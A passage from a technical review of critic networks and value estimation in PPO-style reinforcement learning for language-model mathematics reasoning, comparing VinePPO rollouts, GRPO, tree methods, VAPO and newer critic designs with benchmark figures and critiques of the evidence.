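|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: 0.5, then 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| True values: 0.5, then 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

The penalty on the true values is 0.04, but they fit the outcomes so much better that their total loss is lower. A critic with enough data and training would learn them. The penalty can explain flat predictions only if something else also keeps the critic from learning the better fit.

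Long responses make it harder for the critic to learn that the value changed partway through. The loss pulls all predictions within a response towards the same number, so the critic can learn about the change only from other responses that took a different step and earned a different reward. Those responses use different words, so the critic has to recognize good and bad steps in many forms, which it doesn't need to do to make a flat prediction.

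Li and colleagues identify a second obstacle. Neighbouring prefixes differ by one token, so the critic's representations of them are very similar. If the final layer computes V = w·h from a representation h, its gradient at each position is 2(V − R)h. Similar representations therefore produce similar updates, which move neighbouring predictions up or down together. In their measurements, these gradients remained closely aligned throughout training and were less similar between positions farther apart. A response with thousands of tokens may therefore give the critic only a few distinct updates.

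Replacing the squared loss with cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, does not remove the difficulty. For a single response, cross-entropy is also lowest when all predictions equal the response's reward. Wang and colleagues trained ordinary critics with both losses for the same fixed policy, and the critics got 50.5 per cent of signs right with the squared loss and 50.7 per cent with cross-entropy.

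Li and colleagues used FrozenLake to test whether flattening occurs outside language. In this small simulated maze, an agent must cross slippery ice, where moves have partly random results, to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so the value of a square is the probability of reaching the goal from there. They enlarged the maze without changing the training settings, and the critic's map of values became smoother and less accurate as the maze grew.

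The maze experiment shows that critics can flatten values even without unusual wording, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the variance penalty. Doubling the side of a maze quadruples the number of squares, so with fixed training settings the critic gets less data on each one. Too little data would also produce a smooth, inaccurate map of values. Increasing the training data along with the maze size would separate these causes.

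### Unfamiliar text or a flattening objective

Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect instead that unfamiliar text causes the errors, because the critic memorizes early steps and fails to generalize to the more varied later ones. The training schedule makes this plausible. Over a full run, the policy generated 64 responses to each question, so the critic was trained on each question with 64 outcomes, but probably on most prefixes near the end of a solution with only one.

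The two explanations lead to different expectations:

| Test | If unfamiliar text is the cause | If the objective is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Prefixes that many training responses share | Predictions follow the changes in value | Predictions stay too flat |
| Prefixes further from the training data, at equal position and value | Larger errors | Similar errors |
| Direction of the errors | Either, depending on how the network extrapolates | Towards the response's average |
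| More varied training responses, same loss | Smaller errors | Little change |
| Same responses, loss applied at fewer positions | Little change | Predictions vary more within a response |

The growth of error along the solution, which prompted the memorization hypothesis, does not help to choose between the explanations. If the policy solves a problem six times in ten and the critic predicts 0.6 at every token, the critic's error is zero at the start. By the end, the true value is near 1 for six responses in ten and near 0 for the other four, so the mean absolute error is about 0.48. The error has grown even though the critic's prediction never depended on the text. True values spread out as solutions unfold, so any critic that fails to follow them will have larger errors towards the end.

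Kazemnejad and colleagues also compared sampling temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, where higher temperatures produce more varied text, during the first third of training. Training with Monte Carlo values progressed faster at the higher temperatures, whereas PPO gained nothing from them and diverged at 1.0. Since the two methods differed only in how they estimated values, the critic must have caused the divergence. It may have failed because the text was unfamiliar, but a higher temperature also makes outcomes less predictable and changes the true values. Varied text alone evidently does not make PPO diverge, because Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both trained PPO at a temperature of 1.0 and their models improved substantially.

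Wang and colleagues measured sign accuracy on problems from the training set, so the critic's failure there could not be due to new problems. They also repeated the test with a fixed policy, which rules out changes in the policy as the cause. The ordinary critic trained with the squared loss still scored 50.5 per cent, with a confidence interval from 49.2 to 51.8. However, the responses were freshly sampled, so their later prefixes could still have been unfamiliar in wording.

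The clearest evidence that the training objective contributes to critics' errors comes from an experiment by Li and colleagues. They applied the loss at only a few well-spaced positions in each response, and the critic tracked changes in value more closely, even though each response still supplied only one outcome. This suggests that a shortage of varied text does not explain all of the error. The experiment does not measure how much of the remaining error comes from unfamiliar prefixes.

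The two causes may also be less separate than the dispute implies. A critic that had perfectly memorized a training response would predict its final reward at every position, because that was the only target it saw there. To learn how the true values change within a response, it needs repeated examples of similar prefixes with different outcomes, which long responses lack. To test this directly, one could choose pairs of prefixes on either side of a decisive step, have the policy complete each prefix a hundred times, and add the results to the critic's training data. If the critic then learned the change in value, scarce data would be the main cause. If it still predicted almost no change, the cause would be the loss or the similar updates to neighbouring prefixes.

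### What errors in both directions do to training

A critic whose predictions vary too little overrates the worst prefixes and underrates the best. This differs from the failure in deep reinforcement learning, where an agent seeks out the actions with the most inflated values. Kazemnejad et al., Li et al. and Wang et al. also trained their critics with λ = 1, so there was no bootstrapping to spread errors.

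With the same setting for the policy, a token's advantage is R − V(s), where s is the prefix before it, so PPO gives no bonus for moving towards an overrated prefix. Once there, an error of +0.4 lowers the advantage of every possible next token by 0.4, good and bad tokens alike. These reductions cancel on average. For any number b(s) that depends only on the prefix,

Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) b(s) = b(s) ∇ Σ π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0,

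where the sums run over all possible next tokens a. As Li and colleagues point out, this result concerns the expected gradient. In a finite batch the errors do not cancel exactly, and they can also affect which updates PPO caps when it uses the same batch more than once.

A critic's errors make credit assignment less precise. In the example of sin²x = 0, if the response earned a reward of 0, the Monte Carlo values give tokens after the false claim an advantage close to 0, because the solution was already almost certain to fail. The false claim gets an advantage close to −1, and so do any correct tokens written from prefixes whose value was already near 1. A critic that predicted about 0.6 throughout would give every token an advantage of about −0.6, so the tokens after the mistake would be penalized as much as the mistake. These misplaced penalties cancel out over many responses, but training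 then needs more of them.

With such a critic, PPO works much like GRPO, which gives every token of a response the same advantage. Li and colleagues' benchmark results are consistent with this. On seven sets of mathematics problems, PPO averaged 37.6 per cent accuracy and GRPO 39.3 per cent with a 4-billion-parameter model. With an 8-billion-parameter model, PPO averaged 48.5 per cent and GRPO 47.9 per cent. Kazemnejad and colleagues had already suggested that weak critics could explain why simpler methods do about as well as PPO.

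A critic can greatly overestimate values on input from outside its training domain. Wu and colleagues used the critic's prediction at the last token of a response to measure confidence in the answer. Their model had been trained only on mathematics. It solved 38.7 per cent of BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems, and the critic's calibration error was 0.061. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, it answered 3.1 per cent correctly, and the calibration error was 0.665. With so few correct answers, almost all of that error must be overestimation, which puts the average prediction near 0.7. Their other figures imply that at least 73 per cent of all SimpleQA responses were wrong answers that the critic scored at 0.5 or more.

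The critic remained well calibrated on mathematics problems that the model usually failed, so difficulty alone does not explain the contrast. It may have predicted a success rate typical of its training problems, or it may have overrated answers because they were written in a confident style. Its scores were still somewhat informative, since a correct answer outscored a wrong one 73 per cent of the time. PPO training on factual questions would have lowered the scores by training the critic on thousands of failures. Wu and colleagues used the scores only to decide when to withhold an answer, so the experiment did not steer the model towards text that the critic overrated.

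## Replacing the critic with Monte Carlo rollouts

The continuations that researchers use to check a critic can also replace it. VinePPO, a version of PPO developed by Kazemnejad and colleagues, estimates the value of a prefix by having the policy finish the solution several times. It does this without using a network to predict the value of unfamiliar text, which removes the first ingredient of the deep reinforcement learning failure. However, the method requires much more generation.

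### The VinePPO algorithm

For each response that the current policy writes in training, VinePPO does the following:

1. Split the response into reasoning steps, for example at line breaks.
2. At each boundary, feed the text so far back into the policy, sample K continuations and take their Monte Carlo value, V̂.
3. Compute the advantage of each step as V̂(prefix after the step) − V̂(prefix before the step). For the last step, the response's own reward replaces the first term.
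4. Give every token in the step that advantage and update the policy with PPO.

The policy trains only on the original response. VinePPO discards the continuations once it has counted their successes.

The current policy generates each continuation from the prefix being evaluated, so the continuation's expected reward is by definition the value of that prefix. The average of K such rewards is therefore an unbiased estimate of that value, even for K = 1. This also holds on an entirely new reasoning path, because the estimate uses no data from other prefixes. If the policy cannot reach a correct answer from an unfamiliar prefix, the continuations fail and the estimate is low.

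The method requires returning to an earlier state. This is easy for a mathematics solution because the text is the whole state, but restoring a transcript doesn't undo actions the language model has already taken, such as sending an email.

### The credit for one step

With K = 9, VinePPO estimates values for a ten-step response by sampling nine continuations from the bare problem and nine from the end of each of the first nine steps, 90 in total. Continuations that start later are shorter. If all steps have the same length and each continuation is as long as the text it replaces, the 90 continuations contain 495 steps, or 49.5 times as much text as the response itself.

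Suppose three of nine continuations succeed before step 4 and seven of nine succeed after it. The advantage of step 4 is 7/9 − 3/9 = 0.44, with a standard error of

√(0.33 × 0.67/9 + 0.78 × 0.22/9) = 0.21.

Step 4 probably helped, but how much is uncertain. The estimate of 7/9 is also subtracted when computing the advantage of step 5. If the true value at that point is 0.6, step 4 gets 0.18 too much credit and step 5 gets 0.18 too little. These errors cancel in the sum of the advantages over the response, which always equals the final reward minus the estimated value of the problem.

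PPO with λ = 1 also gives an unbiased gradient, but its advantages include noise from everything written after the step. In this example, even a perfect critic would leave a standard error of 0.42, because a response that reaches a prefix with a value of 0.78 still ends in a single success or failure. Using nine continuations halves that noise. Some of VinePPO's gain over such a PPO run could therefore come from averaging out this noise, and would remain even if the critic made no mistakes.

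### Results on short solutions

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested VinePPO with two open models, RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on the MATH competition problems and the easier school word problems of GSM8K. The other methods tested included GRPO and RLOO, which compare whole responses to the same problem, RestEM, which repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions, and DPO+, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected solutions. The figures are test accuracies in per cent.

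| Method | RhoMath, GSM8K | RhoMath, MATH | DeepSeekMath, GSM8K | DeepSeekMath, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40.3 | 15.5 | 69.6 | 32.8 |
| RestEM | 42.8 | 17.3 | 72.0 | 34.9 |
| RLOO | 44.5 | 17.3 | 75.3 | 36.8 |
| GRPO | 44.6 | 17.8 | 74.8 | 36.4 |
| DPO+ | 46.4 | 19.2 | 74.4 | 37.6 |
| PPO | 50.1 | 18.1 | 78.9 | 42.8 |
| VinePPO | 53.4 | 23.0 | 80.1 | 46.0 |

VinePPO scored highest in all four settings, beating PPO by 1.2 to 4.9 points. PPO also beat GRPO in every setting, though by only 0.3 points in one, so even a critic that could hardly rank individual steps seems to have helped somewhat.

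Every method trained on 64 responses per question, but this count leaves out VinePPO's extra continuations, so running time is a fairer basis for comparison. Each VinePPO iteration took up to five times as long as a PPO iteration with the 1.1B model and up to twice as long with the 7B model. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy on MATH 3.0 times faster with the 1.1B model and 1.51 times faster with the 7B model, because it needed 9 and 2.8 times fewer updates, respectively. All the settings had been tuned for PPO, so they did not favour VinePPO.

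A fifty-fold increase in generated text adds so little time because inference software generates many continuations in parallel, at up to 5,000 tokens a second on one GPU for a 7B model. VinePPO also avoids training a critic, which takes 112 gigabytes of memory for a model of that size.

With RhoMath on MATH, increasing the number of continuations, K, raised accuracy from 19.9 per cent at K = 1 to 21.2 at K = 3 and 23.0 at K = 9, compared with 18.1 for PPO. Larger values of K also led to more progress per hour.

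The result for K = 1 is surprising, because the advantage of a step is then the difference between two single outcomes. Where both values are 0.5, its standard error is 0.71, while a perfect critic with λ = 1 would reduce it to 0.5. One possible reason VinePPO still did better is that many prefixes are nearly certain to succeed or fail, and even a single continuation almost always gives an accurate estimate for those. However, a margin of 1.8 points is too small to support much of an explanation.

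These were small models from before long reasoning traces became common. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found MATH solutions averaged about eight steps. Guo and colleagues built on VinePPO's code and matched its accuracy with DeepSeekMath on MATH while estimating values for far fewer prefixes. They took the baseline scores from the VinePPO paper, so their work supports the general method but does not independently reproduce VinePPO's results.

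In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested VinePPO more independently, using their own implementation. On a small graph puzzle that their model initially solved about 20 per cent of the time, VinePPO needed fewer iterations than Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO. But each iteration took about five times as long, so VinePPO may not have been faster overall.

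### One average for the whole problem

GRPO and RLOO also work without a critic, but they estimate only one value per problem, from the rewards of a group of responses:

RLOO: Âᵢ = Rᵢ − (average reward of the other responses)

GRPO: Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If three of eight responses are correct, RLOO gives each correct one an advantage of 0.71 and each wrong one −0.43. GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation, gives 1.29 and −0.77. This division gives rare outcomes more weight, so a single correct response out of eight would get 2.65.

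GRPO and RLOO give every token in a response the same advantage. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes GRPO as making VinePPO's kind of estimate only at the start of the problem. Because neither GRPO nor RLOO estimates the value of individual steps, unfamiliar text halfway through a solution can't cause errors in such estimates.

Scoring a response only as a whole penalizes good steps for mistakes elsewhere in it. Sampling more responses helps average this out, but *EPIG-Tree* (2026) points out that many complete responses differ only in unimportant tokens or formatting. VinePPO instead samples extra continuations from the points between steps, where a difference in outcomes shows which step mattered.

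Step values may account for less of the benefit than the table suggests. Guo and colleagues also trained RhoMath on GSM8K with a filter that updates the policy only on tokens to which it had given a probability below 0.9. The filter raised GRPO's accuracy from 45.7 to 53.6 per cent, about the same as VinePPO's published 53.4, without estimating the value of any step. Their own method, which does estimate values within a response, scored 55.0 per cent without the filter and 56.7 with it. Its lead over GRPO thus shrank from 9.3 points to 3.1 once both used the filter. More precise credit assignment still helped, but much of GRPO's disadvantage had come from training on tokens that the policy already gave a high probability.

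### Fewer boundaries and shared continuations

The amount of extra text VinePPO generates grows roughly with the square of the response's length when steps stay the same length. With K continuations per prefix, a response of n equal steps needs about K(n + 1)/2 times its own length in continuations. For an 8,000-token response in 100-token steps, nine continuations per prefix total about 2.9 million tokens. Generating them at 5,000 tokens a second takes almost ten minutes for one training response.

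*Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) describes the compute that Monte Carlo rollouts require as prohibitive for modern long reasoning tasks. Guo and colleagues left VinePPO out of their tests on long responses for the same reason.

One way to use fewer continuations is to estimate values at fewer places. In their version for short solutions, Guo and colleagues count the tokens to which the policy gave a probability below 0.9 and start a new segment after every five of them. The value of a prefix can hardly change while the policy writes tokens it was almost certain to write, so boundaries there would waste continuations. In one of their examples, a model multiplies 600 by 300 instead of 24 by 300, and its low-probability tokens include the digit 6 where the error begins.

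On GSM8K, these segments gave better accuracy than splitting at line breaks or into three parts with equal numbers of tokens, and they used the smallest sampling budget of the three methods. Starting a new segment after every two uncertain tokens was only slightly better than after every five, but starting one after every 100 was much worse. For short solutions, credit evidently needs to distinguish between parts of the response, but not between individual tokens.

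Long responses contain too many uncertain tokens for this to save enough, so Guo and colleagues arranged the continuations as a tree. The policy writes six openings of 600 tokens, continues each with six alternative segments of 600 tokens, and completes each of those in six ways, which gives 216 full solutions. The value of a prefix is the average reward of the solutions that pass through it, and the advantage of a segment is its value minus the average value of the six segments written from the same prefix. Unlike VinePPO, the method also trains on these solutions.

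The tree provides much less detail late in a response. The value of the first segment is estimated from 36 solutions, that of a second segment from six, and that of a final segment from one. All tokens after the first 1,200 share a single advantage, as in GRPO, except that the shared prefix is longer. Guo and colleagues argue that the early parts of a solution are more uncertain and so need more samples. But a mistake 2,000 tokens into a response gets the same advantage as the correct work around it.

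They compared the tree with GRPO on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes long reasoning traces. Training allowed at most 4,000 tokens or so. The accuracies on MATH500 depend strongly on how much room the model had when tested:

| Length limit in testing | Before training | GRPO | Tree of segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2K tokens | 56.6 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| 4K tokens | 74.0 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
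| 32K tokens | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

The lead over GRPO falls from 11.6 points to 0.8 as the length limit rises. More precise credit assignment seems mainly to have helped the model reach answers in fewer tokens, and the model solved few additional problems when it had enough room to finish.

Other methods also use trees. *TreeRPO* (2025) reports that the average accuracy of a Qwen2.5-Math model rose from 19.0 to 35.5 per cent, but this gain includes any improvement that ordinary reinforcement learning would have produced. *GraphPO* (2026) tested several tree methods, including that of Guo and colleagues, with a 16,384-token limit and a budget close to that of 64 separate responses. In its formula for a tree's budget, each prefix branches into three. A five-level tree then requires 363 segments and produces 243 complete solutions, whereas 64 separate responses of five segments each require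 320 segments. The additional solutions are less useful than separate ones because 81 solutions share each opening segment.

Trees can also reduce the total amount of text. In tasks where a model acts over several turns, *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) used 16 to 38 per cent fewer tokens with trees than with GRPO's separate attempts.

*Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) notes that many tree methods keep a learned model, using a PRM or another model as a judge to score the branches. Unlike averages of checked answers, these scores can still be systematically wrong on unfamiliar text.

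A method that samples extra continuations may improve results just because it samples more. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) controls for this by giving GRPO additional complete attempts in place of the continuations from chosen points. Without such a control, an improvement over GRPO does not show that better credit assignment was the cause.

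### When every continuation fails

If all nine continuations from the prefix before a step fail, and all nine from the prefix after it also fail, the step's estimated advantage is zero. A prefix with a value of 0.01 produces nine failures 91 per cent of the time, so on hard problems most steps get no credit or blame.

Prakash and Buvanesh tested this limit with puzzles in which a model must find a path through a star-shaped graph. In the hard version, ten paths of ten nodes lead away from the centre, and only one ends at the target. Their model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never produced a correct answer, and VinePPO's continuations never reached one during training, so every advantage stayed at zero. Neither sampling more continuations per prefix nor training for about five times as long as with Dr. GRPO helped.

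VinePPO has a better chance where success is rare but possible. If it samples nine continuations from each of ten prefixes, and each continuation has a 1 per cent chance of success, at least one of the 90 will succeed about 60 per cent of the time. However, VinePPO doesn't train on the text of the successful continuation. If one of a prefix's nine continuations succeeds and all those from the neighbouring prefixes fail, the step leading to that prefix gets an advantage of 0.11 and the next step gets −0.11. A method that trains on its continuations, such as the tree method of Guo and colleagues, can learn from the solution itself.

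Prakash and Buvanesh did succeed when they replaced half of the training problems with easier ones, graphs with five paths of five nodes each. The model eventually learned to solve the hard version too, with no change to the reinforcement learning algorithm. Not all easier problems helped. After training that included graphs with only two paths, the model often explored two branches and then gave up. Paths of only two nodes didn't help either, because the model could solve those by looking up one entry in the list of connections.

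### Values that belong to one policy

Another way to supply the missing signal is to have a stronger model write the continuations. Prakash and Buvanesh tried this with Rewarding Progress, a method that supplements the final reward with step advantages measured under a second model. They used two such models, which solved about 65 and 85 per cent of the hard puzzles. Between 50 and 60 per cent of steps then had a nonzero advantage, but the model being trained still solved none of the puzzles, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters.

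They suspect that the stronger models were too different from the one in training, so the continuations correctly measured the value of the steps for the stronger models, but not for the model being trained.

Monte Carlo rollouts can also misjudge a state when a weaker policy plays them in place of the model. *ProAct* (2026) uses Monte Carlo values in interactive environments, where a language model with 4 billion parameters took 3 to 6 seconds to reason through a single move. That was too slow for playing every continuation, so a random policy plays them instead. The average return from these rollouts is an unbiased estimate of how well random play would do from that state. It can still rank moves usefully if positions that are good for random play are also good for the model, but the sampling doesn't guarantee this.

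Even estimates from the right policy go out of date as training changes that policy. VinePPO samples new continuations at every iteration. Guo and colleagues spread the 216 solutions from each tree over eight iterations, partly to avoid overfitting to a few questions, so some updates use advantages estimated from an earlier policy's samples. They report that clipping, PPO's limit on policy changes, took effect at a rate of around 0.1, and they regard this as evidence that the reuse is safe. That rate reflects how far the probabilities of the sampled tokens had moved, but checking whether the advantages were still accurate would have required sampling again from some of the same prefixes with the newer policy.

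## Training a critic that tracks values better

Monte Carlo rollouts take too much compute when responses run to thousands of tokens, whereas a critic scores every prefix in a single pass. A critic that tracked values well would therefore provide step-level credit with little compute. Researchers have tried to build one by changing its starting weights, its training target, the positions that count in its loss, the form of its output and the number of critics. Most of these changes raised benchmark scores, but there is much less evidence that they made critics better at telling good steps from bad ones.

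### Starting weights

Yuan and colleagues used PPO to train the open language model Qwen2.5-32B on problems from the AIME competition. Accuracy fell from the start of training, and responses became much shorter. The checker's score did not depend on response length, so the advantages had to be the cause.

They traced the problem to the common practice of starting the critic from a reward model. A reward model learns to score complete responses at their last token. It tends to score an unfinished response low because the text is incomplete, and the score rises as the end approaches. PPO treats each rise as a sign that the latest token helped. With λ = 0.95, the weights in the advantage formula add up to 20. If the score rises by 0.002 with every token, then every token far from the end gets an advantage of about +0.04, whatever it contributes.

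Yuan and colleagues found that the bonus was largest for the earliest tokens, and they conclude that it led the model to write shorter responses. This explanation is incomplete, because a bonus that is equal for every possible next token would have no effect on average. The bonus probably differs between tokens. A token that begins the final answer makes the response look more complete than one that opens a new line of reasoning, so it raises the critic's score more, and a λ below 1 rewards that rise directly. The policy would then drift towards text that the critic overrates, faster than new outcomes could correct the critic. If so, this collapse is the closest that PPO critics have come to the failure known from deep reinforcement learning.

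In value pretraining, Yuan and colleagues froze the policy, had it write responses, and trained the critic on the observed rewards before starting PPO. Response length then no longer collapsed. The critic's loss fell quickly at first and then slowly, which they interpret as the critic first finding the right range of values and then learning which tokens help. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, AIME accuracy was 20.6 per cent with 50 pretraining steps, 30.1 per cent with 100 and 25.1 per cent with 150. They suspect overfitting at 150 steps. They did not compare the critic with Monte Carlo values, so its improvement has to be inferred from the policy's scores.

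### Reward decay and separate lambdas

A second fault lies in the critic's training target. A λ below 1 weakens the final reward there just as it does in the advantage:

| Tokens before the end | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 0.00004 | 1 |

The rest of the target is bootstrapped from the critic's own estimates for later tokens. At λ = 0.95, a critic that scores early prefixes too low is therefore trained mostly on its own low scores, and the correction spreads back slowly from the end of the response.

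Yuan and colleagues set λ to 1 for the critic and left it at 0.95 for the policy, where less noise speeds up learning. They combined this with pretraining and called the method Value-Calibrated PPO. With an 8,000-token limit, accuracy on AIME rose from 5.6 to 41.9 per cent, and GRPO reached 35.8. With a 16,000-token limit, the new method reached 49.0 per cent and GRPO 38.9. Their introduction reports a rise from 5.6 to 49.0 per cent, which compares a run at the shorter limit with one at the longer limit.

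The evidence for using separate λ values for the policy and critic is less direct than it looks. With the critic's λ fixed at 1, policy λ values of 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 1 gave scores of 34.3, 41.3, 41.9 and 29.4 per cent. The run described as lacking separate lambdas also scored 29.4 and matched the λ = 1 run on two other measures, so it seems to have used 1 for both networks. If so, the comparison shows that the policy benefited from a λ below 1, but not how much a critic λ of 0.95 hurts.

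### What VAPO adds

*VAPO* keeps both repairs and adjusts the policy's λ to the length l of each response:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × l).

This gives 0.95 for a response of 400 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000, so the reward affects a roughly constant share of the response. Its weight falls to 37 per cent at a point one-twentieth of the response's length from the end, and to about 0.7 per cent at one-quarter. The advantages in the first three-quarters of a long response still come almost entirely from changes in the critic's predictions, so the method relies heavily on the critic tracking values well.

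Four further changes concern the policy. A wider upper limit on PPO's updates leaves more room for improbable tokens to become likelier. Every token counts equally in the loss, so long responses get more weight. An extra loss trains the model to imitate its own correct responses, and each batch contains 16 attempts at each of 512 problems instead of single attempts at 8,192. The full method reached 60 per cent on AIME 2024 with the same 32-billion-parameter model, and three repeated runs agreed to within a point. Removing one change at a time gave these results:

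| Version | AIME 2024 accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| Without value pretraining | 11 |
| Without separate lambdas | 33 |
| Without length-adjusted λ | 45 |
| Without the wider update limit | 46 |
| Without equal token weights | 53 |
| Without imitation of correct responses | 54 |
| Without repeated attempts | 55 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |

The seven drops add up to 123 points, but the total gain over ordinary PPO is 55. The changes evidently depend on each other, so none of the drops measures a separate contribution. DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that has no critic but shares two of the policy changes, reached 50.

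Wang and colleagues later ran VAPO on two smaller models and found almost no benefit over PPO. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 32.0 per cent with VAPO and 34.6 with PPO, while Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 37.6 with VAPO and 37.5 with PPO. Their PPO already used λ = 1 for both networks. Much of VAPO's gain at 32 billion parameters may therefore have come from replacing default settings that work poorly for long responses, though the models and training data also differed.

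### A loss at three positions

Li and colleagues blame flat predictions on the variance penalty and near-identical updates. To address both, they apply the squared loss at only three positions, which are 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the way through the response. They add a fourth at 95 per cent for responses of at least 6,144 tokens. The critic still predicts a value at every token, and nothing else in PPO changes.

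To judge the critic, they subtracted each response's average from both the predictions and the Monte Carlo values, which leaves only the error in how values change within a response. Mean squared error fell by 36, 11 and 21 per cent at 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the way through the response. The sparse critic had been trained at these positions, so the figures are weak evidence about the tokens in between. In plots of six selected problems, though, the sparse critic's whole curve was closer to the Monte Carlo values. Each critic scored responses from its own policy, so the two were measured on different text.

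Average accuracy on mathematics rose from 37.6 to 45.6 per cent with the 4-billion-parameter model and from 48.5 to 50.5 per cent with the 8-billion-parameter model. Using three, four or eight positions worked well, but with 16 or 64 the training reward fell almost to that of ordinary PPO.

Whether the positions are fixed or random seems to matter more than their number. Three random positions gave 36.6 per cent, slightly less than ordinary PPO. This is expected if training draws new positions for each response, because a loss averaged over random positions has the same expected value as the full loss, apart from the weight it gives to long responses. The variance penalty therefore remains on average, with more noise. Fixed positions change the objective, since most relative positions never enter it. Placing them at 20, 50 and 80 per cent of the response gave 44.7 per cent, so the exact choice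 is not critical.

The extra training position at 95 per cent of the response matters. Without it, accuracy was 44.1 per cent, and the share of repetitive responses rose from 1.1 to 18.3 per cent. A critic that gets no training near the end of long responses may fail to lower its score when the model starts repeating itself.

### Adding up changes in log-odds

Tracking-Value PPO, the method of Wang and colleagues, has the critic predict changes in value and add them up. The idea follows from Bayes' rule. Let V be the probability of success at a prefix s, and let the policy write the token a. The new value is the probability of success given that token:

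V′ = V · P(a | s, success) / P(a | s),

and the probability of failure is

1 − V′ = (1 − V) · P(a | s, failure) / P(a | s).

Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(a | s):

V′/(1 − V′) = V/(1 − V) × P(a | s, success) / P(a | s, failure).

The odds of success are multiplied by a ratio that compares how often the token appears in successful and in failed continuations. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

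log-odds after the token = log-odds before it + log of that ratio.

Suppose the value is 0.6 and the policy writes a token that begins 10 per cent of successful continuations but 40 per cent of failed ones. The odds of success fall from 1.5 to 1.5 × 10/40 = 0.375, which corresponds to a value of 0.27.

The critic outputs one number per token and converts the running sum of these numbers into a probability. It learns from the same final outcomes as an ordinary critic, using cross-entropy. Any sequence of values between 0 and 1 can be represented this way, so the cumulative form changes only which sequences are easy to learn. When similar prefixes produce similar outputs, an ordinary critic's values stay roughly flat over the response, while a cumulative critic's values rise or fall steadily.

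With eight responses per problem, the policy's average mathematics accuracy rose by 7.0 points on Qwen3-4B-Base (from 34.6 to 41.6 per cent) and by 8.4 points on Qwen3-8B-Base (from 37.5 to 45.9). GRPO reached 35.4 and 38.5 per cent. On five programming benchmarks with a third model, the average gain over PPO was also 7.0 points. The largest gain, 15.5 points on LiveCodeBench, is inflated because PPO had left the model worse on that benchmark than it was before training.

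### Why the cumulative critic helps

Better tracking of steps is unlikely to be the whole explanation. With a fixed policy, the cumulative critic correctly predicted the direction of 52.71 per cent of value changes, compared with 50.70 per cent for an ordinary critic trained with the same loss. The cumulative critic's score rose to only 53.94 per cent on changes larger than their standard error.

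Wang and colleagues also report that advantages had the right sign 15 to 20 points more often than with PPO once training was under way. This measure says almost nothing about the critic. With λ = 1, the advantage is R − V(s), so any prediction strictly between 0 and 1 gives successful responses a positive advantage and failed ones a negative one. The reference advantage, which uses the Monte Carlo value, has the same sign unless all 128 continuations ended like the original response. In that case it is exactly zero, and the scoring rule counts the critic as wrong. The score therefore depends mainly on how many prefixes still had an open outcome. The share of intervals with a nonzero Monte Carlo change is a rough indicator of that, and its difference between the two methods follows the reported gain closely:

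| Policy updates | Difference in share of nonzero changes, points | Gain in advantage sign accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 13.8 | 15.3 |
| 300 | 14.8 | 16.6 |
| 400 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| 500 | 19.0 | 19.4 |

The critic's output statistics also suggest that it doesn't assign credit sharply to individual steps. The first output averaged −0.027 in log-odds with a standard deviation of 0.005, so nearly every problem, easy or hard, started with a value of about 0.49. Later outputs had a standard deviation of 0.0021. If fifty tokens all deviated by that much in the same direction, they would move a value of 0.5 by less than 0.03. If these figures describe a fully trained critic, it registers gradual trends over hundreds of tokens but would miss most of a sudden fall from near 1 to near 0.

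Part of the gain comes from the loss function. An ordinary critic trained with cross-entropy did better than PPO but worse than the cumulative critic. A cumulative critic trained with squared error did worse than either. Stability may also contribute, since policy updates were smaller than with PPO and the policy's outputs stayed varied for longer. A variant with a separate output for the starting value did distinguish problems from the first token, but it trained less stably, and Wang and colleagues rejected it.

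One result suggests that the cumulative critic does track values better. It kept its lead when the policy's λ was 0, where advantages before the last segment consist only of predicted changes in value between segments. That lead would be hard to explain if those changes were pure noise. One could test this further by replacing the predictions within each response with a smooth curve that has the same start and end. If the policy improved just as much, step-level tracking would not be the cause of the improvement.

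### Predicting a distribution over values

*Start Classifying* (2026) replaces the critic's single output with probabilities for 101 narrow ranges of value and trains it with cross-entropy loss. For an observed reward of 1, the training target is a small bell curve centred on 1, which spreads probability over neighbouring ranges. PPO uses only the average of the predicted distribution, so a critic that puts half the probability near 0 and half near 1 gives the prefix a value of about 0.5.

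The paper tests this against a strong version of PPO with critic pretraining and several of VAPO's policy changes. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method raised average accuracy across five competition sets from the baseline's 15.9 per cent to 18.7 per cent. It also raised coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, from 38.5 to 48.1 per cent. Coverage was 40.7 per cent before training, so the PPO baseline had slightly reduced the range of problems the model could solve.

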